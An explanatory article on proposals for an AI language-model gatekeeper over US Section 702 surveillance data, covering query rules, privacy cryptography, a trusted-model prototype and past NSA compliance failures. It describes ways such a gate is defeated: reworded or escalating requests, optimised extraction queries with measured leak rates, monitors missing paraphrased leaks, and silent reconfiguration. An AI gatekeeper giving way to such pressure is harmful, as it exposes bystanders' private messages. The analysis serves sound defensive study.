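# Can an AI intermediary be trusted to gatekeep access to sensitive surveillance data?

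## What an AI gatekeeper over surveillance data would do

An AI gatekeeper over surveillance data is a proposed software system that would control officials' access to private information held by a government. Officials would send requests to the system instead of searching the database themselves. The system would decide whether the rules allow a request, run the search if they do, and return only what the rules let the official see. Supervisors, agency lawyers and auditors do parts of this work now. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is the obvious candidate to take it over because both the rules and the requests are written in ordinary prose.

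A gatekeeper is any person, team or system that decides whether to grant a request for data and what the requester sees. The operator is the agency that runs the gatekeeper, and its own staff are usually the ones requesting the data.

An AI gatekeeper would often control access to bulk data, which covers many people, most of whom nobody suspects of anything. It can include intercepted messages, call records and phone location histories. Agencies collect some of this data and buy the rest. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes US government purchases of detailed records of Americans' movements, communications and associations from commercial data brokers. An investigator may have a good reason to look up one person, but the same database makes it just as easy to look up anyone else in it.

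### How Americans' messages get into Section 702 data

Much of the public record on this kind of gatekeeping comes from surveillance under one American law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from companies such as Google, AT&T and Verizon without individual warrants. An agency chooses a target and identifies the email addresses and phone numbers the target uses, and the company must hand over the target's communications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which works largely in secret, approves the general procedures once a year but does not rule on individual targets.

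The agencies had about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, wrote the report. The board lacked a quorum and did not vote on it.

Section 702 does not allow agencies to target Americans, but they still collect Americans' messages when those Americans communicate with a target. Officials call this incidental collection. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), an explainer from a policy institute that wants the law tightened, gives the example of a foreign journalist in London with sources in the British government. An agency may target the journalist if it expects those sources to tell the journalist something useful about relations with the United States. It then also collects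 messages from any American friend, relative or colleague who writes to the journalist, even if none of these people has done anything wrong.

PCLOB says Section 702 is not a "bulk" programme because agencies pick each target individually. That fairly describes how the data is collected, but a gatekeeper would control access to everything that has accumulated. This includes the communications of people who corresponded with some 350,000 targets, and most of them are very likely not suspected of anything.

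Analysts at the National Security Agency, the CIA, the National Counterterrorism Center and the FBI may search the stored messages. Under the rules, a query is the use of one or more terms, such as a name or phone number, to retrieve stored content or metadata (the record of who wrote to whom, and when). A US-person query uses a term reasonably likely to identify a specific American citizen, permanent resident, company or association. The FBI can search only the messages of the approximately 3% of targets who are relevant to its open national security investigations.

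With narrow exceptions, every query has to meet a three-part standard, which appears in each agency's procedures:

1. Purpose: the person searching must aim to retrieve foreign intelligence information.
2. Justification: she needs a specific factual basis for thinking that such information is "reasonably likely" to turn up.
3. Design: she must tailor the query reasonably, so that it does not pull in other information unnecessarily.

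By statute, "foreign intelligence information" includes information that relates to the country's ability to protect itself against attack, sabotage, terrorism, weapons proliferation, foreign spying and, since 2024, the international drug trade. If the information concerns an American, it must be necessary to that ability, not merely related to it.

The April 2024 law that renewed Section 702, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), added people to the FBI's query process. An FBI analyst must write down her factual basis before she runs a US-person query, and a supervisor or FBI attorney must approve it. Afterwards, an FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer each review the record. An AI gatekeeper would replace or join these human checks.

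### One request and four jobs

In a hypothetical case, the FBI has an open investigation into an arms broker abroad who is a Section 702 target. The broker has emailed an American aid worker, and an analyst wants to search the surveillance data for her email address.

The gatekeeper first has to judge the request. Before applying the three-part test, it must determine whether the email address belongs to an American, because the extra duties depend on nationality, which the address does not show. According to the FBI's querying procedures (2024), this may take "a case-by-case assessment by a trained intelligence professional". The procedures also include exceptions. For example, "Boeing 737" contains the name of an American company but does not count as a US-person term when the analyst is only describing an aircraft.

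The gatekeeper would next check purpose, meaning whether the analyst wants to learn about the broker or build a file on the aid worker. It would have little evidence of this besides what the analyst wrote in the form. Justification is harder to judge. "A target wrote to her" is a specific fact, but whether it makes foreign intelligence likely depends on the message. A question about which checkpoints the aid worker's convoys use would make it more likely than a note thanking her for blankets. Many real messages would fall between these, and the phrase "reasonably likely" sets no numerical threshold. The gatekeeper would also check the query's design. The analyst could ask for everything to or from the aid worker's address, or only for her exchanges with the broker since the spring. An aid worker in a war zone may well correspond with several targets, including a local official or two, and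 the wider search would return all of that correspondence.

If the gatekeeper approves the narrow version, it runs the search itself, choosing the datasets, terms and dates. The system holds the access instead of the analyst, which is the important change from present practice. It could also search in stages. Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) distinguishes content, such as the text of an email or a recorded call, from metadata, such as addresses and times. A cautious gatekeeper would check the metadata first and open the messages only if the aid worker appears in it.

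An AI gatekeeper would differ most from current practice in how it limits the results of a query. Today, an approved query shows the analyst the raw messages, and minimisation rules then restrict what she may pass on. She may not identify an American in a report without that person's consent, unless the identity is necessary to understand the foreign intelligence or assess its importance. An AI gatekeeper could apply such limits before the analyst sees anything. Suppose the search finds four messages. In one, the broker asks about checkpoints; the other three concern a delivery of tents and the illness of one of the aid worker's drivers. The system would release the first message, with the aid worker's name replaced by "a US person", and withhold the rest. Researchers call the general aim structured transparency, which means designing a flow of information so that each party learns only what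 the parties agreed. This would improve privacy, but a wrongly withheld message would be very hard to notice, because the analyst would not know it existed.

The gatekeeper's last job is to keep a log, because auditors work from records and will probably miss a search that leaves none. Section 702 requires a technical procedure that logs every US-person query term. An AI gatekeeper's log would also need the request as the analyst worded it, the decision and the reasons for it, the search as the system ran it, and a note of what the system withheld. If the system refuses a request and the analyst rewords it, the log should include both versions.

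*US 12,393,719 B2* (USPTO, 2025), a patent from outside surveillance, describes a system that combines three of these jobs. The system checks a user's identity, permissions and past activity, and looks for sudden changes in the scope or frequency of queries. It then fetches the item from a private database and redacts, deletes or substitutes parts of it under privacy rules. A patent is not evidence that a system works, and checking permissions is much easier than deciding whether a message from an arms broker amounts to a specific factual basis.

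### How a gate fails, and what "trusted" means

People can defeat a gatekeeper without hacking it, by pressuring it until it approves a request. The analyst might resubmit her request with a stronger justification each time, or claim an emergency. RISAA waives prior approval when the person searching reasonably believes the query could help avert a threat to life or serious bodily harm.

Bypass means reaching the data by another route. She could buy the aid worker's phone location from a data broker. She could also skip the query and read through the arms broker's messages by hand until she found the aid worker's. The Justice Department has told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff may already be reading Section 702 data manually instead of running queries.

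Reconfiguration means changing the rules or the software. If the operator edits the gatekeeper's instructions so that any message from a target counts as a sufficient factual basis, the aid worker's request goes through on the first attempt, and so does every similar request. Small settings can have this effect. Until 2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user opted out, and many staff searched it without meaning to.

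Whether people can trust an AI gatekeeper depends on whether it judges requests correctly, whether it holds up under pressure, whether its operator can change it, and whether outsiders can check it. Each question needs its own answer. A system might do well on a set of test requests and still approve a request it had refused when someone resubmits it for the third time. Even a system that never gave way would offer little protection if its operator could quickly replace it with a more permissive version. The system's accuracy also needs to be compared with that of the human process, which has a high reported compliance rate. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the US-person queries the FBI identified in RISAA's first year were compliant.

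### Why people want one, and why others object

An AI gatekeeper that answered in seconds could remove some of the burden FBI staff face when they search surveillance data. The Justice Department suggested to PCLOB that the long form, attorney approval, repeated audits and fear of discipline may be putting staff off searches they ought to make. The FBI used 119,383 US-person query terms in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, though the Brennan Center points out that the recent counts leave out searches through one FBI tool. No one has systematically studied the causes of the fall.

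An AI gatekeeper might also be more consistent. One analyst's misunderstanding of the rules caused most of the query errors that reviewers found at the FBI between December 2023 and May 2024. Software would apply the same reading of the rules to everyone, which is an improvement only if that reading is right.

The third attraction is that fewer people would read private messages, though the evidence for this is thin. CETaS (2023), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, recommended considering automated systems that intrude on privacy somewhat in the short run but reduce intrusion in the long run. It said someone would first need to develop a way to measure the reduction.

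Critics worry instead about the AI itself. EPIC, an American privacy group, warns of the threat from "unaccountable AI systems" that scrutinise massive amounts of data, and Just Security argues that large language models increase the risks that purchased and warrantless data already pose. Both are mainly concerned with AI as a search tool, but their concern also applies to a gatekeeper, because one that opens four messages to decide which to release has processed all four.

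Faster access is itself a reason to object, because delay protects the people in the database. In April 2024 the FISC treated the drop in FBI queries as itself a sign that the bureau's searches had become less intrusive. If an AI gatekeeper removes the paperwork, the number of searches may well rise again, even if each one is proper. The Brennan Center also complains that Section 702 oversight already relies almost entirely on the executive branch policing itself, and a gatekeeper run by the same agencies would not change that.

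### The law in December 2026

Section 702 itself lapsed on 12 June 2026, when its repeal took effect automatically. RISAA had renewed it only until April 2026. That month the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191 (ABC News, 2026), but then settled for a stopgap (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). In June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributes Democratic opposition to the renewal to that choice. According to the digital rights group EFF, Senate Democrats refused to move their bill forward and the House rejected even a short renewal.

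Collection continues because a transition rule keeps existing orders in force, under FISC supervision, until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). In March 2026, the court approved another year of collection and issued a secret ruling that, according to CyberScoop, blocked certain tools for analysing communications. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). If Congress passes nothing by then, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

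In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, also wants a vote this year, because he expects "a very different 702" to emerge from the next Congress. Demand Progress and 26 other groups wrote a letter opposing the use of the defence bill to restore the law (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, records no decision since.

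The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, which wants Section 702 made permanent, argues that warrant requirements would make intelligence collection "more difficult, if not impossible". PCLOB's staff say US-person queries helped the FBI stop a possible attack on American infrastructure in 2023. The Brennan Center replies that in the few cases where such searches were useful, the government could apparently have got a warrant, relied on the person's consent or invoked an emergency exception.

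The outcome determines who judges the request about the aid worker. Under the warrant proposals that the Brennan Center describes, the analyst could still check whether the aid worker's address appears in the data, but would need a court order to read the messages, except in an emergency or under another exception. An AI gatekeeper would then not decide whether the analyst may read them. It would only run the search, trim the result and keep the record.

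## Proposed designs and what they can guarantee

Someone has to build the barrier that enforces the ruling on the aid worker request, whether a judge or a machine makes that ruling. Computer scientists have been designing such barriers for more than twenty years, mostly without language models. Some of their guarantees rest on mathematical proof while others hold only as long as particular officials keep refusing people who outrank them, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

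### Structured transparency in five parts

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) starts from three everyday problems. The copy problem is that once the analyst has a copy of the aid worker's email, no technical barrier stops her from passing it on. The bundling problem is that the broker's question about checkpoints may be in the same email as news of a sick driver, so the analyst cannot easily get one without the other. The recursive oversight problem is that a supervisor who checks what the analyst reads has then read it too, and somebody has to watch the supervisor. The paper's framework divides the control of information into five parts, and the aid worker's case needs all of them.

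Input privacy means that whoever processes the information cannot read it. The technicians who maintain the gatekeeper, and any company that hosts it, could not read the aid worker's messages while the system searched them.

Output privacy means the recipient cannot infer from the answer facts it was supposed to leave out. Replacing an aid worker's name with "a US person" does not achieve this if the released message also mentions a clinic that only one American runs.

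Input verification lets the gatekeeper confirm where its information came from. A digital signature could show that the messages are the ones the email company handed over, and that the request came from an analyst assigned to the arms-broker case. Without such a check, a recipient usually cannot tell whether someone altered a record before sending it, which *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls the edit problem. But a signature under the analyst's factual basis proves only that she wrote it, not that it is true.

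Output verification lets an outsider confirm that the system processed the data as it was supposed to. An auditor could check that it searched only the aid worker's exchanges with the broker and released only one of the four messages, without having to read the other three. Trask and colleagues see this as the solution to the recursive oversight problem, because the auditor learns only the result of a specific test.

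Flow governance concerns who controls the arrangement. According to the paper that proposes the framework, even when the other four parts work, the question remains of who has the authority to modify the flow. The paper's physical example is a safe-deposit box that needs several keys. In the aid worker's case, the question is who can loosen the factual-basis rule.

Software for parts of this exists. In *Syft 0.5*, Hall, Jay and colleagues (2021) built a system in which data stays with its owner while someone else sends computations to run on it. The owner approves each request for results by hand or through an automatic policy. They demonstrated the system on images of handwritten digits. To verify outputs, they still relied on the credibility of the authority that had vouched for the other party. Bluemke and colleagues describe a plan to use the same software to let outside researchers audit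 recommendation systems at Twitter and Microsoft. In both cases the data's owner wants to keep outsiders from seeing too much. An intelligence agency holds the data and also wants to read it, so a policy set by the owner gives the aid worker very little protection.

### A barrier between the analyst and the data

The earliest well-funded attempt at a gatekeeper for this kind of data came out of Total Information Awareness (TIA), an unpopular surveillance project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2002. TIA aimed to find terrorist plots by looking for patterns in visa applications, car rentals, ticket purchases and similar records, most of them privately held. DARPA also gave the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a Xerox laboratory, a 42-month, $3.5 million contract to work on protecting the people in those records, according to InternetNews' *DARPA Funds TIA Privacy Study*.

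PARC's "privacy appliance" was to be a separate device between the analyst and each database, run by someone independent of the government. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), it would block combinations of queries that identify ordinary citizens, give identifying data only to authorised users, and keep an audit trail that nobody could alter. InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering* adds that officials would in theory have needed the equivalent of a search warrant to get names or narrow a query to a handful of people. With such a device, the analyst might have learned that eleven Americans had written to the arms broker, but not that the aid worker was one of them.

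The National Research Council found large gaps in the plan. The designers proposed to report people only in groups of a minimum size, but said little about how analysts would use grouped data. The plan did not address what happens after an authorised user receives fully identified files. Several databases that each release only information that is safe on its own can still expose people when someone merges the releases.

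Congress stopped TIA's funding in 2003, which also ended work on the appliance. Much of the data-mining research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, with new project names and often under the same contracts. The search tools survived without the appliance, which is a reason to doubt that a safeguard will stay with the system it was built for.

The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), written after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, worked out the architecture more carefully. It concluded that no kind of targeted collection could fully replace bulk collection, and turned to controls on how analysts use the data. In its design, the data sits behind an isolation boundary, and analysts can access it only by sending a query to a "guard", which applies the rules and logs both the query and the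 result.

For simple queries, the guard can require proof. Suppose the analyst asks for everyone who has been in contact with a given phone number. The database returns the contacts with the call records that support each one, and a small, separate program checks that every contact appears in a record with that number. This shows that the answer contains nothing extra, though not that it is complete. A similar program could confirm that every message released to the analyst passed between the aid worker and the broker after a certain date, but no such program could confirm that foreign intelligence was "reasonably likely" to turn up.

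The committee wrote that if the isolation holds, the guard is the main weak point, and the only practical defence is to keep its rules and code as simple as possible. A large language model is far from simple. It has billions of parameters and takes free text as input, and no one can establish what it will do by reading its parameters. The sensible response is probably to surround the model with simple mechanical limits on dates, addresses and the number of messages, so that a mistaken approval can release only a limited amount of data.

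The committee also suggested that automatic controls may be harder to override than manual ones, because changing software usually takes more work than changing a procedure. That argument, too, is weaker if the gatekeeper is a language model that follows written instructions, because changing them takes about as long as rewriting a memo.

### How two harmless counts reveal one person

Withholding names does not stop an analyst from learning about a particular person. Suppose the gatekeeper refuses to say whether the aid worker has written to the arms broker, but answers statistical questions. The analyst asks how many people in the database have written to the broker, and gets 412. She repeats the question, excluding anyone who matches the aid worker's age, employer and district, and gets 411. If only the aid worker matches, the analyst now knows that the aid worker has written to the broker.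 A rule against releasing small counts would not have prevented this, because both answers are in the hundreds.

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical defence. It requires random noise in every answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, take two databases D and D′ that differ by one person, and let M be the noisy procedure that answers the question. For every set S of possible answers,

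Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a person can lose from an answer, and a smaller ε means better protection. One person can change a count by at most 1, so a designer can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. The distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. With ε = 0.1, the noise moves each answer by 10 on average. The analyst might see 405 for the first count and 419 for the second, and she would learn almost nothing by subtracting one from the other.

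The definition also limits how much she can learn. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that the aid worker had written to the broker, the noisy first count can make her at most 52.5% sure. This limit holds even if she already knows everyone else's record, so the second count cannot raise it.

She could ask each question 10,000 times. If the system adds fresh noise each time, the noise averages out and the typical error in the difference shrinks to about 0.2, which is small enough to reveal the missing person. A privacy budget prevents this by limiting the total ε. If the limit is ε = 1 and each answer uses 0.1, the system stops after ten answers. Even if all ten are about the aid worker, the analyst who started out 50% sure can end up at most 73% sure.

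Trask and colleagues rightly say that such techniques give strict upper bounds, but those bounds depend on numbers that somebody chooses. An operator who resets the budget every morning removes most of the protection without changing the algorithm. The method is also useless for the analyst's request to read one email, because enough noise to hide the aid worker would make the email unreadable.

### Splitting the keys

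Encryption can do more for investigations that look for a particular person. In the High Country Bandits case, the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks when they were robbed. It compared the lists, found one phone that appeared on all of them, and arrested its owner, who was one of the robbers. The FBI also obtained the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a way to get the one number without the rest, and Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, made it faster.

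The method needs several government agencies, each with its own secret key:

1. A repository holds the phone numbers under a layer of encryption for every agency. This encryption is randomised, so the same number looks different each time it appears.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a new one, using a temporary key and a different scheme in which identical numbers produce identical code. The layers can come off in any order, so no agency sees a phone number along the way.
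3. The agencies compare the coded lists and find the entries that appear in all of them.
4. If there are more matches than expected, any single agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read anything. Otherwise the agencies decrypt the matches and leave everything else encrypted.

A test on 150,000 records, with three servers standing in for the agencies, took 10.5 minutes, down from 116.2 minutes in the original version. The 2016 paper also covers contact chaining, which starts from a suspect and gathers the people the suspect has called, then the people those contacts have called. If everyone calls 30 others, three steps reach 30³ = 27,000 people. One call to a popular pizza place brings in all its recent customers. The protocol collects the 27,000 encrypted entries in under two minutes, and the agencies can then look for the few that also appear on another list.

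This works because "appears on all three lists" has an exact meaning. The protocol could check whether the aid worker's address is among the contacts of both the broker and a second suspect, but it cannot evaluate what she wrote. The encryption stops any one agency from reading the data alone, but the agencies can still read it if they all agree to.

How much protection split keys give therefore depends on the people who hold them. Suppose release needs three of five keyholders, and each gives in to improper pressure with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is

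10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. If all five answer to one superior, who gives in with the same probability, the chance is 10%, exactly what it would be with a single key. The cryptography is identical in both cases.

Requiring more keys also raises the chance that a proper request is blocked, because keyholders can wrongly refuse. The last column below assumes that each keyholder independently refuses a proper request one time in ten.

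| Keys needed | Wrongful release, independent keyholders | Wrongful release, one superior controls all | Proper request blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 10% | 41% |

Real keyholders would fall somewhere between full independence and full obedience. If a crisis makes all five give in together on one request in twenty, and they act independently the rest of the time, the chance of wrongful release under the three-of-five rule is about 6%, nearly all of it from the crises. Five copies of one language model would likewise give less protection than five independent keyholders, because wording that gets past one copy will probably get past the others.

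Some cryptographic designs leave the decision to people and try to make it harder to hide afterwards. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes such a system for court surveillance orders that stay sealed for long periods. Judges, investigators and companies publish commitments, which keep their contents secret but make any later change detectable. They then use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that their actions match the commitments. They can also compute national totals together without disclosing individual cases.

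Frankle and colleagues found that this design runs efficiently at the scale of the federal courts. Stephen William Smith, a federal magistrate judge quoted by MIT CSAIL (2018), hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea once the proof of concept became reality. In the aid worker's case, the commitment would stop an analyst from improving her justification after an auditor had asked about it, but it would not reveal whether she had invented the original.

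### A language model as the trusted third party

None of these protocols can determine whether an email concerns checkpoints or blankets. AI might fill that gap, which is why some researchers think it could make surveillance less intrusive. Trask and colleagues, among them Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can report that a bag is safe without revealing anything more about its contents. A human searcher would see everything in the bag. A model that read the aid worker's messages, reported the one about checkpoints and kept nothing else would do much the same job as the dog. But the comparison makes the software look safer than it is in one respect, because a model can be retrained much faster than a dog to search for something else, such as political leaflets.

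Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into a general design in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. People who do not trust each other agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs the model will accept and the outputs it may give. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could each enter their wealth and allow only the answers "first" and "second". The model must keep no memory of what it has processed and be good enough at the task, and information must flow only along fixed, checkable paths.

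Restricting a gatekeeper's outputs limits how much data can leak, even if the model is easily tricked. A gatekeeper that can answer only "grant" or "refuse" discloses at most one bit of information per request, however cleverly someone words it. But repeated requests can reveal more, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among a million. A gatekeeper that releases the text of emails can disclose far more in each response.

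The design also fits surveillance badly because the aid worker, unlike the two millionaires, cannot approve the prompt. She does not know that anyone is asking about her, so a court or watchdog would have to agree to the terms on her behalf. Shumailov and colleagues also prefer to settle in advance what the model will do. They allow that it might receive limited authority to decide which queries to run, authority an AI gatekeeper would use on every request, but warn that this needs careful balancing against transparency and control.

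The paper calls the resulting guarantees "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, partly because ordinary language is too imprecise to state exactly what the model should compute. In a small test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, checked whether proposed colourings of a thousand random graphs gave neighbouring points different colours. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. That model is long out of date, and even it did better at writing code to do the check. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but a lower error rate would still not prove that a model will answer correctly.

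Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built the first working version. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. They trained three small models to resist questions designed to extract secrets, then added a monitor, a separate model that checks each answer and has it rewritten if it reveals protected details. They tested the system on public collections of documents, treating names, places and similar items as the secrets.

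When attackers used queries optimised to extract the secrets, the unprotected models leaked them in 49% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and task. With all the protections in place, leakage fell to between 0% and 4%. The training alone was unreliable. In one database test, it raised one model's leakage under indirect questioning from 61% to 89%, and adding the monitor cut it to 5%.

These are good results, with some weaknesses that matter for surveillance. The same model, Qwen3-8B, served as both the monitor and the judge of whether an answer had leaked a secret in paraphrase, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the monitor. A 4% leak rate is also high for a gate that insiders can use every day. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in twenty attempts would be more than half. The prototype also answers anyone's question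 as long as the answer omits the listed secrets. It doesn't assess whether the person asking has a good enough reason, which is the hardest part of the aid worker's case.

Speed is another obstacle. To stop an observer from learning which records matter to a query, the system reads every record in a fixed order. The models take roughly two or three seconds per record, so a single machine would need more than two days to read 100,000 records. Duddu and He call anything larger prohibitive. A gatekeeper for Section 702 data would have to give up some of that secrecy or narrow the search first. Running a model of similar size entirely under encryption would be slower still, taking about five minutes to produce each word or part of a word.

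The prototype's most useful feature for oversight may be its receipts. For each run, the chip signs a record of exactly which model ran, its instructions and inputs, and what it produced. A court that had approved one version of a gatekeeper could use these receipts to detect that the agency had swapped in another. This depends on the chip's manufacturer being honest, on nobody finding a way to spy on the chip from outside (for instance, by timing its work), and on someone with the power to object checking the receipts.

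### Who may change the flow

The proofs in these designs apply to a system as configured. Differential privacy limits how much an answer reveals for a given privacy budget. Encryption keeps data unreadable without the required keys, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proofs don't guarantee that the budget will stay the same, that the keyholders will remain independent, or that the analyst has told the truth about the aid worker. A language model's leak rates are measurements, and they apply only to the attacks tested.

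The National Research Council's 2015 committee wrote that controls on use mainly restrain analysts and others without authority, and that detecting misconduct by people in authority requires several independent audit paths. It also thought that some manual checks would always be necessary to confirm that the automatic controls were running and that their settings matched the rules. The committee suggested sending forbidden queries into the live system to see whether it catches them, which would be easy to do with an AI gatekeeper. Such a test would detect an unannounced loosening of the rules as well as an ordinary fault, but only if someone outside the operator's chain of command chose the queries.

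Even a perfectly governed AI gatekeeper can control access only to the data placed behind it. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, surveyed people who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies about the agencies' use of commercial data. None had binding power to delay or block a contract with a data seller, and all but one group said nobody informs them when an agency signs one. Agencies can also search data that stays on a company's servers, which Interface calls mediated access. Interface wants this practice to have a specific legal basis and overseers to receive full logs. Without safeguards of this kind, agencies can easily bypass the gatekeeper by using commercial location data.

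### Whether better gates invite more surveillance

Some critics think researchers should not build these tools at all. PARC met this objection in 2003, when eWeek's column *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* argued that its device was meant to facilitate "fishing expeditions". PARC's side answered in eWeek's *Privacy Appliance Is OK* that the research was about how to protect individuals if the government did get access to private databases. That description is fair, but it leaves out the political effect of being able to say that a privacy device exists.

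Feigenbaum and Ford discuss objections to their own work in more detail in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*. Officials might cite a protocol that protects bystanders in one narrow kind of search as proof that mass surveillance in general is harmless, and the lawmakers they need to convince will mostly lack the technical knowledge to see the difference. A limit on how many people a warrant may expose could be set too high to have any effect. The tools might also entrench data collection. If engineers find a way to route phone calls without creating revealing records, agencies that depend on those records will resist the change, and a privacy-preserving way to search the records would weaken the argument for eliminating them.

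They accept that these concerns are reasonable. But they argue that democratic governments will keep searching private data because voters want them to catch criminals and terrorists, that agencies now collect most of this data in readable form, and that researchers who refuse to help leave this unchanged. Their conditions for helping include public laws, open-source code, independent analysis and a real division of power among the agencies that hold the keys.

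TIA's history supports both sides. Opponents got the programme cancelled, and the data mining continued out of public view without the privacy research, which is roughly what Feigenbaum and Ford would predict. But DARPA had been funding the privacy appliance while it built the search tools, and only the search tools survived. The critics' argument seems stronger when a gatekeeper has been promised but not built, as is still the case with an AI gatekeeper for Section 702 data. Supporters of the law could already cite the prospect of such a gatekeeper as a reason not to require warrants.

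## Automatic gates that agencies and police have already used

Agencies and police forces already use software to enforce access rules, and courts and auditors have documented how some of it failed. Most of these gates did a much simpler task than an AI gatekeeper would. They checked a phone number against a list, or a typed word against a set of banned ones, and did not have to decide whether foreign intelligence was "reasonably likely" to turn up. They still let through much that the rules prohibited, sometimes for years, often because people could reach the data by routes the software did not cover.

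### The approved-number rule

From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily copies of their call records, which show who called whom and when but not what anyone said. Congress ended the programme in 2015. Nearly all the records concerned people whom nobody was investigating. The court wrote in its *Order* of 2 March 2009 that this alone would ordinarily have been enough reason to refuse permission. It allowed the collection because the government swore that the data was vital and promised strict limits on access.

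The main limit was that an analyst could start a search only from a phone number the NSA had approved. Approval required specific facts that would make a reasonable person suspect a link to one of the terrorist groups the order covered. For an American number, the NSA's lawyers also had to check that the suspicion did not rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. From an approved number, the analyst could follow calls outwards for up to three steps, the same contact chaining that Segal and colleagues later tried to make more private. A gatekeeper could check a number with a simple lookup in the NSA's database, which by January 2009 held about 27,000 approved numbers and 63,000 unapproved ones.

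One automated process broke the rule from the start. Every day, the NSA's computers compared incoming call records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or about 11%, had approval. A match on an approved number set off automatic chaining. A match on an unapproved number produced a notice to staff, who could then decide whether to seek approval, so the NSA was searching the records with unapproved numbers to help decide which to approve.

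But the NSA told the court in its first report, in August 2006, that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign one had met the standard. It repeated much the same description in later reports until December 2008. The lawyer who drafted the first version had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and nobody corrected it. The NSA later explained that some staff thought the rule covered only "archived" records, not records that had just arrived. The court found this hard to believe, since the NSA decided when to archive records and could have avoided the rule by delaying. In a February memorandum, the U.S. government (2009) conceded that the court's order had not authorised this use of the alert list and that the descriptions were wrong.

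Justice Department lawyers spotted the problem on 9 January 2009, in a meeting with NSA staff, according to a review that the NSA (2009) completed that June. By then the process had been running under the court's orders for more than two and a half years.

The first repair introduced another error. From 20 to 24 January, the NSA used its entire database of approved numbers as the alert list. About 600 of those were American numbers that its lawyers had never reviewed. To get the programme started quickly, staff had loaded them in 2006 because the NSA had already reported them to the FBI and CIA as having terrorist ties. Forty-six of these American numbers generated alerts before the agency shut the process down. Over the life of the programme, the NSA had marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the required legal review, roughly 1,000 of them through a mistake in a bulk upload.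 Software that checked numbers against the list perfectly would still have let all of these through.

### Searches that analysts did not know they were making

A second automated tool, whose name the government has blacked out, also broke the rule. It showed analysts whether a phone number appeared in the NSA's databases, how many other numbers that number had been in contact with, how many calls there had been, and when the first and last took place, but it did not list the other numbers. Analysts could run the tool themselves, but it usually ran in the background when they used something else.

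The U.S. government's *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009) explains that the NSA had configured this tool in May 2006 to include the court-restricted records without requiring an approved number. The tool combined results from several databases into one summary without showing their sources, so analysts with no permission to use the restricted records unknowingly received information from them. NSA technical staff discovered this on 18 February 2009, during a system-wide review that the agency's director had ordered because of the alert list.

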